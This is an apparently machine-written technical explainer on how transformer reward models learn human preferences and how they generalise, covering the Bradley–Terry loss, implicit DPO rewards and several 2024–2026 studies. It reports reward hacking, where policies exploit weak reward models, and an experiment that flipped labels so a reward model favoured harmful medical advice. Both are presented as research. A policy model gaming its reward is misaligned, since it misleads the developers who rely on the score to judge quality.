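# Transformer Reward Models: How They Predict Preferences, What They Learn and How Well They Generalise to New Prompts

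## Reward models and why they must judge prompts they have not seen

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a chatbot's reply to a request. Replies that people would prefer more strongly should score higher. Developers make a reward model by further training a language model on human comparisons, in which someone read two replies to the same request and picked the better one. They use the scores mainly to train other language models, but also to choose among drafts of an answer or to sort training data. Almost all the text a reward model scores in this work is text that no person has compared, so its usefulness depends on whether what it learned from a limited set of comparisons carries over to other text.

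A prompt is a request, and a response is the reply to it. A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The policy is the language model that writes responses and that developers are trying to improve. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results.

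### One comparison, from the annotator to the policy

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a linen tablecloth, and a language model writes two responses. One gives three steps: harden the wax with ice, scrape it off, and iron the rest into a paper towel. The other is a longer piece on stains in general, with headings. An annotator, usually a paid contractor with a set of guidelines, reads both and clicks on the first. The dataset now contains the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, but not the reason for it. The annotator may have preferred the first response because it mentioned ice, was shorter or had no headings, and a single choice isn't enough to determine which of these mattered.

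The reward model then scores each response separately, giving, say, 0.3 to the ice and 0.8 to the essay. This order is wrong, so the training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that training can change) to raise the first response's score and lower the second's. It sets the size of the adjustment using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability. It then repeats the process with the next pair.

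The policy isn't trained directly on the annotator's comparison. Instead, perhaps weeks later, it gets a score for its own response to a different prompt, such as one about red wine on a wool coat. The annotator's choice affects that score only through a tiny change in the reward model's weights. In *Rufus-Air*, a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. They left the human choices out of the training entirely and used a ready-made reward model to score the policy's responses.

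Developers often ask another language model, rather than a person, to pick the better response, which costs far less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with the probability that an AI judge does. Any bias in the judge can then distort the reward model and any language model trained with it.

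### The network underneath

The policy and the reward model are both transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Reward models normally compute their score from the final token's hidden state after the last layer, which can carry information from the whole prompt and response.

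Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In the process it learns grammar, many facts and something of what a good explanation looks like. Fine-tuning is any later, shorter training that adjusts the pretrained weights for a narrower purpose. Developers can make an assistant by fine-tuning on example conversations. To make a reward model, they replace the part of the network that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then fine-tune on preference pairs.

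Pretraining uses far more text than training on comparisons. The responses in HH-RLHF's 75,815 usable pairs total about 11.5 million tokens, while the model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun, was pretrained on more than 14 trillion. So a reward model learns most of what it can detect in a text during pretraining, which is one reason to hope that it can judge responses to prompts outside its training set.

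### Training a policy against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps: collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model to them, and training the policy to raise the reward model's score. The last step is a loop in which the policy generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In a common version, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If sixteen responses to a prompt average 2.0, one that scores 3.5 counts as +1.5 and one that scores 1.0 counts as −1.0.

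Left at that, the policy could wander anywhere the score led it. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and the full objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π writes to it, r the reward model's score, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take each response the policy writes, ask how many times likelier the policy makes it than the frozen copy does, take the logarithm, and average. A response that has become twenty times likelier costs about 3β, since the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. The constant β sets how tight the leash is, and it can be very small: StepFun used 0.001 in the final stage of its training. The reason for a leash is that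 annotators typically compared text from something like the starting model. Far from there, the policy may find responses that score well without being good, a failure that goes by the name of overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Even a modest training run produces a large amount of text that no one has judged. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for 200 steps. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, or 512 responses, for a total of 102,400 new responses over the run.

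Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible responses of a hundred tokens. Any finite dataset therefore leaves out practically all of them, and even a light rewording is strictly speaking a new input. This alone proves little, because most of those strings are gibberish and a decent network may well treat paraphrases alike. They also make the more worrying observation that, as training proceeds, the policy moves steadily away from the text the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate where it used to interpolate.

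Reward models can also be used without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-n, the policy draws n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Data filtering uses the same method to choose training data. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several responses to each prompt from another company's model and used a reward model to select the best one as an example to imitate. One experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) created preference pairs without an annotator by labelling the highest-scoring of eight responses "chosen" and the lowest-scoring "rejected". When a reward model selects training data in these ways, its mistakes on unfamiliar prompts are passed on to the next model through that data.

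### From Atari to chatbots

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked better. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions of all kinds.

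Reward modelling became harder as the inputs became more varied. A reward model for one Atari game only has to score that game, and one for summaries scores summaries of new posts, but the task is always the same. After InstructGPT, reward models had to score responses to anything a user might type.

### What reward models are for in 2026

For a few years, comparisons were the main source of reward for language models, but they no longer are. Where a program can check the answer, developers now mostly use verifiable rewards. The program compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs tests on code. As Baldo and colleagues point out, training can continue much longer against such a reward than against a preference model before the policy starts gaming the reward.

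Many laboratories now use rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a prompt (for the tablecloth, perhaps "gives the steps in order" and "warns that a hot iron can scorch"). A language model acting as judge checks the response against each criterion and combines the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production systems that use rubric-like criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines, though the companies often document the practice only in part.

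Amazon's recipe has eight stages, which Chang and colleagues ordered largely by how easily the policy could game the reward. Mathematics and code come early, with rewards that a program can verify. RLHF comes last, so that the policy spends as little time as possible under the reward they trust least. For that stage they used Skywork-Reward-V2, an open Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. This short stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the other benchmarks they monitored moved by 1.3 points at most. The creative-writing figure still trails the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the assistant that another developer built from the same base.

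Other laboratories divide the work differently. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in 21 environments with mostly verifiable rewards, then added a separate RLHF stage. The reward model for that stage is generative, meaning that it writes out its judgement as text, and it learned from human preference data, some of it newly collected. StepFun also trains a generative reward model on preference pairs for the tasks it cannot verify. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of learned reward model. DeepSeek has moved furthest from the classic design. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it dropped reward models that output only a number and had the policy itself judge responses using rubrics, though it kept a small set of human annotations.

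Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, argue for continuing to learn from comparisons because a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, whereas a preference model can pick up qualities that people recognise but struggle to list. This is plausible in their own examples, clinical counselling and creative writing. They also cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate language-model responses with a shared rubric. Their argument establishes that comparisons can carry such information, but not whether a given reward model has learned the quality itself or a superficial feature that tends to accompany it. That is hard to determine by inspecting the model, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists opacity among the main drawbacks of preference-based rewards.

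### New prompts, new responses, new preferences

"Unseen" can mean several things, and a reward model may handle one of them well and another badly.

A prompt may involve a topic or type of task that the comparisons did not cover. Amazon's team ran into similar limits and dropped prompts about using tools or following detailed instructions from the RLHF stage, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether a response met a complicated set of constraints. When the team tried HelpSteer3, a more varied public dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. It is not clear that unfamiliarity caused these problems, since these prompts are also harder to judge.

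A reward model may also have to judge new kinds of responses to familiar prompts. On the responses supplied with HelpSteer3, the reward model gave the chosen ones an average score of 9.60 and the rejected ones 2.95, the widest gap of the three datasets the team considered. The problem appeared only when the policy wrote its own responses to those prompts. A policy's writing also changes as models improve. NVIDIA reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly a smaller or weaker one, and it responded by building a new reward model on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* itself.

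The standard for judging responses can also change, even when the prompts and responses are familiar. A company may decide that it wants shorter answers, or psychologists may replace crowdworkers as the judges. An ordinary reward model has a single standard built into its weights. Amazon got shorter answers by subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score. NVIDIA trained its reward model to judge each conversation by written principles supplied with it, so developers can change the standard without retraining.

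Prompts, responses and the people whose judgement defines a good response often change together, as when a reward model is moved from general chat to clinical counselling. If accuracy falls, any of these changes could be the cause. To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time, for instance by having the same annotators compare a newer model's responses to the original prompts.

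## How a transformer is turned into a scorer

Turning a language model into a reward model takes a small change at the output and a new training objective.

### From a prompt and a response to one number

A transformer accepts a single sequence of tokens, so the software first joins the tablecloth prompt and the response about ice with a chat template. This is a fixed pattern that puts special tokens around each message to show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that every stage of training after pretraining relies on this format. A reward model built on an instruction-tuned model therefore starts with a network that already distinguishes a request from a reply.

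The tokens then pass through the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta that many reward models are built on, each token's vector holds 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model finishes by multiplying the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each of about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. In a reward model, as Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, describe it, a single column takes the place of this matrix. That column is the scalar head, w, and the score is

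$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

where h is the final-layer hidden state at one position, the scored token. If h had only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, and w were 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0, the score would be 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. In Llama 3.1 8B the swap removes about 525 million weights and adds 4,096. The new ones usually start at random values, so the score means nothing until training begins.

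The last token is the one scored because information in these transformers passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. Pretraining requires this, since a network that could see the next token would not have to predict it. The hidden state at the word "ice" can reflect the question and the response so far, but not the later advice about ironing. Only the last position has access to the whole question and response. That token is normally an end marker that closes every response, so the network can learn to collect the information used for the score there.

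Computers process texts in batches and fill out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens, so the code has to find the last real token in each text, which is easy to get wrong.

The left-to-right order also makes the hidden states over the prompt identical for any two responses to it. The responses' scores can differ only because of what the model computes from the point where they diverge, although response tokens can draw on the prompt at every layer.

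### Deriving the loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, gives each item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). A network's output can be negative, so reward modellers write each strength as e^r, which is always positive. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ this gives

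$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by the chosen response's strength. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1.

Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That means maximising the product of these probabilities over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes

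$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the annotator chose the ice response, which scores 1.2, over the essay on stains, which scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 69%. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31. The size of that slope, 0.31, is the gradient weight, which scales this pair's contribution to the gradient. It equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response.

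Earlier in training, when the ice response scored 0.3 and the essay 0.8, the probability was 0.38, the loss 0.97 and the weight 0.62. The pair was in the wrong order, so it had twice as much effect on training. Once the preferred response scores 4 points higher than the other, the weight drops to 0.02 and the pair has almost no further effect.

For the scalar head, each training update adds to w the difference between the two hidden states, h⁺ − h⁻, multiplied by the gradient weight and the learning rate (a small constant that sets the step size). That difference contains everything that distinguishes the two responses inside the network, and all of it changes w in proportion to its size until other pairs, in which a short response loses or one with headings wins, change w in the opposite direction.

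### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding 5 to both scores gives the ice response 6.2 and the essay 5.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability is still 0.69, the loss 0.37 and the weight 0.31. In the formula, a factor of e⁵ appears on the top and the bottom and cancels.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the added constant can be different for every prompt. For any function b, the scores r(x,y) + b(x) fit the comparisons exactly as well as r(x,y) does. The comparisons therefore can't determine b(x), the prompt offset. If a response to one prompt scores 6.2 and a response to another scores 1.2, that is no evidence that the first response is better.

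OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a partial remedy. Before reinforcement learning, the team shifted all the scores by one constant so that responses written by its labellers had an average score of zero. This sets the overall level of the scores but doesn't change the differences between prompts.

Multiplying both scores by a constant changes the loss, unlike adding a constant to both. Doubling scores of 1.2 and 0.4 widens the gap from 0.8 to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability that an annotator picks the first response from 0.69 to 0.83. The gap is the logarithm of the predicted odds, so a gap of 0.8 means odds of about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the first response.

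### One scale and no cycles

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response to a prompt a single score, so accuracy, tone, safety and brevity have to trade off against one another at a rate that the comparisons set implicitly. The differences between scores also have to add up. If 69% of annotators prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, each difference is 0.8, and the model has to predict that 83% prefer A to C, even if the real share is different.

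Scores can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, so the best the model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict that either response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that such cycles tend to arise in near ties between answers that differ in style but not substance, in subjective questions with several defensible answers, and in pairs labelled by groups with different tastes. They treat the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic, and kept it mainly because it is simple and makes their results comparable with those of other open reward models. That choice seems reasonable for their data, since they rated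 about 74% of their pairs as low in controversy, but it is less justified for the remaining pairs.

Annotators also often disagree even when there are no cycles. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats every choice as partly random, with more randomness the closer the scores are. Pooling everyone's comparisons does little harm if the disagreement really is random, but people often have reasons for disagreeing.

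### Pooling people who disagree for hidden reasons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they were following. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of the users who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the response but not the family's income, so the model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention the grant.

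For example, suppose 80% of users are well off and find the mention of the grant a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But each vote records only which response a user prefers, not how strongly, and the grant response wins just 20% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore scores it 1.39 below its rival, since log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

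With more than two responses, a reward model can score one highest even though most annotators prefer another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data in which annotators compare every pair equally often, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. Suppose someone asks whether to quit a job, and the possible replies are blunt, diplomatic and evasive. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them in that order, and forty per cent rank diplomatic first, evasive second and blunt last. The blunt reply beats each of the others 60% of the time. The diplomatic reply beats the blunt one only 40% of the time but beats the evasive one every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores the diplomatic reply highest, although most annotators prefer the blunt one.

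Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the voters who favor the blunt reply falsely claimed to prefer the evasive reply to the diplomatic one, the diplomatic reply's average would fall to 40% and the blunt reply would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, pooling does rank responses by their average value to annotators when hidden context acts as the same sort of noise on every response. The grant example violates this condition because income matters a great deal for one response and hardly at all for others. They also show that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't solve the problem. Average value isn't obviously the right target either, because it gives extra weight to whoever feels most strongly, which they point out could be dangerous.

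The same team tested hidden context on HH-RLHF, whose annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which standard applied to which pair. The team measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness half alone, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness half alone, and 25.1% after training on both. On ordinary requests, however, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful response only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 68.2% for the combined model.

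Their remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. A response that annotators judged by conflicting standards gets a wide range, and a cautious developer can rank responses by the low end. In the better of two versions, ranking by the 1st percentile of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement came from using the low end, since ranking by the average of the same ranges gave 32.1%, worse than the standard model.

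Conflicting labels may also push a reward model towards superficial features. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up cues such as text format, though they did not study this closely. A plausible explanation is that the conflicting labels cancel out on substance, so the model learns from whatever features still correlate with being preferred, such as a bulleted list.

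### A recipe from 2025

Skywork-Reward-V2, which Amazon's team used for its RLHF stage, is one of the better-documented reward models. Liu and colleagues built eight versions, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models and from Alibaba's Qwen3. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained on the 26 million left after curation. In over 99% of the collected pairs, a language model wrote the prompt, the responses or both. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the prompts, and creative writing makes up 4%.

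Fewer than 20 trained people, including some of the paper's authors, checked labels over about nine months. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs among the unchecked ones. Language models then labelled those similar pairs, given human-labelled examples as a guide. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team used trained reward models and language-model judges to decide which labels to trust.

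Scores improved more when the human annotators had more information and tools. In a separate test, the average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had written criteria for each pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools.

Training uses only the Bradley–Terry loss, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Early runs made one pass through the data (an epoch) and updated the weights after every 256 pairs. For the final runs, the team raised the batch size to 10,240 pairs and held the learning rate constant, which gave the same final performance with about 35% less computation. They took these settings from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ to train on 15 million pairs made from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With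 batches of 10,240 pairs, one pass over 26 million pairs takes only about 2,540 updates.

A developer can adapt such a model to a new purpose with far fewer resources by using low-rank adaptation. This method freezes each large weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a correction of rank 32 needs two matrices of 4,096 by 32, or 262,144 weights in all. Puri and Prakash adapted Skywork-Reward-V2 in this way with 1,000 pairs, one epoch, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 16 pairs per update, or about 63 updates. They trained the scalar head in full and added a small term to keep scores centred near zero.

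Researchers labelled harmful medical advice as "chosen" to see how easily a reward model could go wrong. Before training on these labels, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version never scored the harmful response higher on 799 test pairs covering eight kinds of advice. Afterwards it did so on 87.6% of them.

Fine-tuning on the harmful labels barely changed the scalar head but did change the hidden states. The angle between the states for sound and harmful advice shrank from 27.6° to 3.5° at the scored token, but only from 28.8° to 22.5° when the states were averaged over all the response's tokens. A control run that trained the model to prefer politer medical advice produced similar shrinkage, but the model still scored the sound response higher on about 90% of the pairs. So the shrinkage seems to come from narrow fine-tuning in general, while the harmful labels determined which response scored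 higher.

The control run also cut the average gap between sound and harmful advice from 37 points to 3. Taken literally, a gap of 37 means the odds that an annotator prefers the sound response are about ten million billion to one. No set of human judgements could justify that figure, so large gaps are better read as a ranking than as probabilities.

### Why training is usually short

Since InstructGPT, the common practice has been to train reward models for one epoch. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts and found that it quickly overfitted with further epochs, as the loss on held-out data got visibly worse. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, with each response appearing in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on the same responses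 repeatedly and overfitted even within one epoch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that putting all of a prompt's pairs into one update fixed the problem.

The loss is part of the cause. Its gradient weight shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so every further pass pushes the two scores a little further apart. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first option with the second a thousand times, and the fitted gap is about right. They compare the first with the third only once, and the first wins with probability 0.73. Whichever wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap in its favour goes to infinity. In the other 27% of cases, full training therefore makes the third option look infinitely better than the first.

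Most preference datasets contain many such cases, because a typical pair appears only once, with one label. Stopping training early keeps the network's predicted probabilities for these pairs from approaching 0 or 1. Zhu and colleagues instead propose softening each all-or-nothing label after every epoch by mixing in the model's own prediction.

The evidence for stopping after exactly one epoch is weaker than the custom suggests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with various settings, and eight of its eighteen best were trained for two epochs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), an earlier study of length in reward models, trained until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. Accuracy had not dropped much even after five.

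These results conflict less with OpenAI's than they appear to, because OpenAI reported a worsening loss, while the other two teams looked at accuracy. If a held-out pair is in the wrong order by 0.8 points and more training widens that gap to 8, its loss rises from 1.2 to 8.0, but accuracy stays the same because the pair was already in the wrong order. A second epoch may therefore do no harm if a developer only ranks drafts, but there is more reason to stop early if the size of the gaps matters, as it does in reinforcement learning.

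## Other ways to get a preference out of a language model

A scalar head is the standard way to get a score from a transformer. Developers can also read a preference from the probabilities a model gives to words, or have the model write a verdict, compare two responses directly or rate several qualities separately. These designs differ in which preferences they can represent and which unfamiliar responses they misjudge.

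### A reward made of token probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the RLHF objective, which is the reward minus β times the KL penalty. For any reward r, the policy that does best on this objective takes the frozen copy's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for r gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best possible one:

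$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the last term is a prompt offset and cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. The first term is the implicit reward. DPO uses it in the loss in place of the scalar head's score and adjusts the policy's weights. After training, a developer can use the policy as a reward model by comparing its probabilities with the frozen copy's.

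A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose tuning has made the four tokens of a short response 2, 1, 0.5 and 3 times as likely. The whole response is then 3 times as likely, and with β = 0.1 its reward is 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11.

An explicit reward model computes its score from one hidden state, using a scalar head. The implicit reward depends on the hidden state before every token and uses the whole unembedding matrix, which has far more weights than a scalar head. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) tested the effect of this extra freedom by training both kinds of model on randomised preference labels. The implicit model memorised the labels almost perfectly, and its loss on clean held-out pairs rose. The explicit model's loss stayed near that of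 random guessing.

### The gap between implicit and explicit models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same three base models. They trained on one dataset at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds of model did about equally well on the held-out pairs, where the explicit model did better in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets it did better in more than 90%. Across five settings with a distribution shift, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit models also did worse than the explicit ones when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed.

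In *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, an implicit reward model also scored lower than models with scalar heads. The DPO-trained Tulu 3 8B averaged 55.4, against 64.7 to 70.0 for three Skywork models. Tulu and the Skywork models learned from different data, so how the reward is read out may explain only part of the difference.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that an implicit reward model can recognise correct answers without being able to write them. This counters one explanation for the gap, which was that raising a response's implicit reward means making the response more probable, so the model should do worse if writing correct answers is harder than recognising them. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of a response's probability to its probability before training.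 A reward gap of 3β between right and wrong answers therefore requires the right ones to become at most about 20 times likelier than before. If their probability started at one in a trillion, the model would still practically never write one.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, implicit models picked the valid route over an invalid one 99.3% of the time, and explicit models did so 98.0% of the time. The implicit models generated no valid routes.

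### How one training step affects other responses

Razin and colleagues found a better explanation by working out what one training step does to the score of a response outside the training data. They hold the hidden states fixed to keep the algebra manageable. A step on one preference pair moves the scalar head by h⁺ − h⁻, times the learning rate η and the gradient weight g. The score of a new response with hidden state h̄ therefore changes by

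$$\Delta r=\eta\,g\;\bar h\cdot(h^+-h^-)$$

The wording of the new response affects its score only through the hidden state. If "freeze the wax" and "harden the wax with ice" produce similar hidden states, a training step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For the chosen response it is

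$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[\text{same token}]-p_1-p_2+s$$

Here p₁ is the probability of the new response's token in the training response's context, p₂ is the probability of the training token in the new response's context, and s measures how much the two contexts' predictions overlap. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "harden" a probability of 0.5 and "freeze" 0.4. The overlap is then about 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. If both responses use "harden", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41, and the new response's reward goes up. If the new response uses "freeze" instead, the coefficient is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49, and its reward goes down. Only one of the two words can fill that place in the sentence, so making one more likely makes the other less likely, even though the advice is the same.

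They also prove that when responses are a single token, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. Each preference pair changes only the columns of the unembedding matrix that belong to its two tokens, so two unseen tokens start with equal rewards and keep them. A scalar head can still rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

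Razin and colleagues also used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled "chosen", and four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit models ranked these responses perfectly, on new prompts as well as old ones. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' rankings of the paraphrases in the wrong direction, as the negative coefficient predicts.

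They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary data. One set learned from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat responses that GPT-4 rated, and another from RewardMATH, a collection of mathematics problems. In all these experiments, training could also change the hidden states, whereas the algebra held them fixed.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
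| UltraFeedback | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better when the wording changed but the task stayed the same. They had no such advantage when the task changed, and after training on chat the implicit models were 10 points better on mathematics and code. The theory doesn't predict a lead of that size, and Razin and colleagues don't explain it. The earlier study by Lin and colleagues covered chat, instruction following and summaries, so it could easily have missed the reversal. Implicit models therefore don't generalise worse in every respect, but they are weakest on new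 wordings of similar content, which a policy keeps producing during training.

Two other differences between the designs could have produced the gap. An implicit model uses hidden states from the middle of a response, which may be misleading because they don't yet reflect the whole text, and it subtracts the frozen copy's log-probabilities. Razin and colleagues tested these by training explicit models on the hidden states of every token, and implicit models without the frozen copy. Neither difference accounted for the gap.

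### Models that write out a verdict

A generative reward model keeps the language model's normal output and gives its judgement as text. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues' main conclusions about scalar heads also hold for this version. In a more elaborate version, the model receives instructions, the prompt and two responses, then writes an explanation followed by a verdict of "A" or "B". A developer who needs a number can use the log-probability of the verdict token, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes.

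Developers often train these judges with the same reinforcement-learning loop they use for a policy. The judge gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the human label and 0 when it doesn't. The explanation isn't scored, so a judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still gets a reward of 1.

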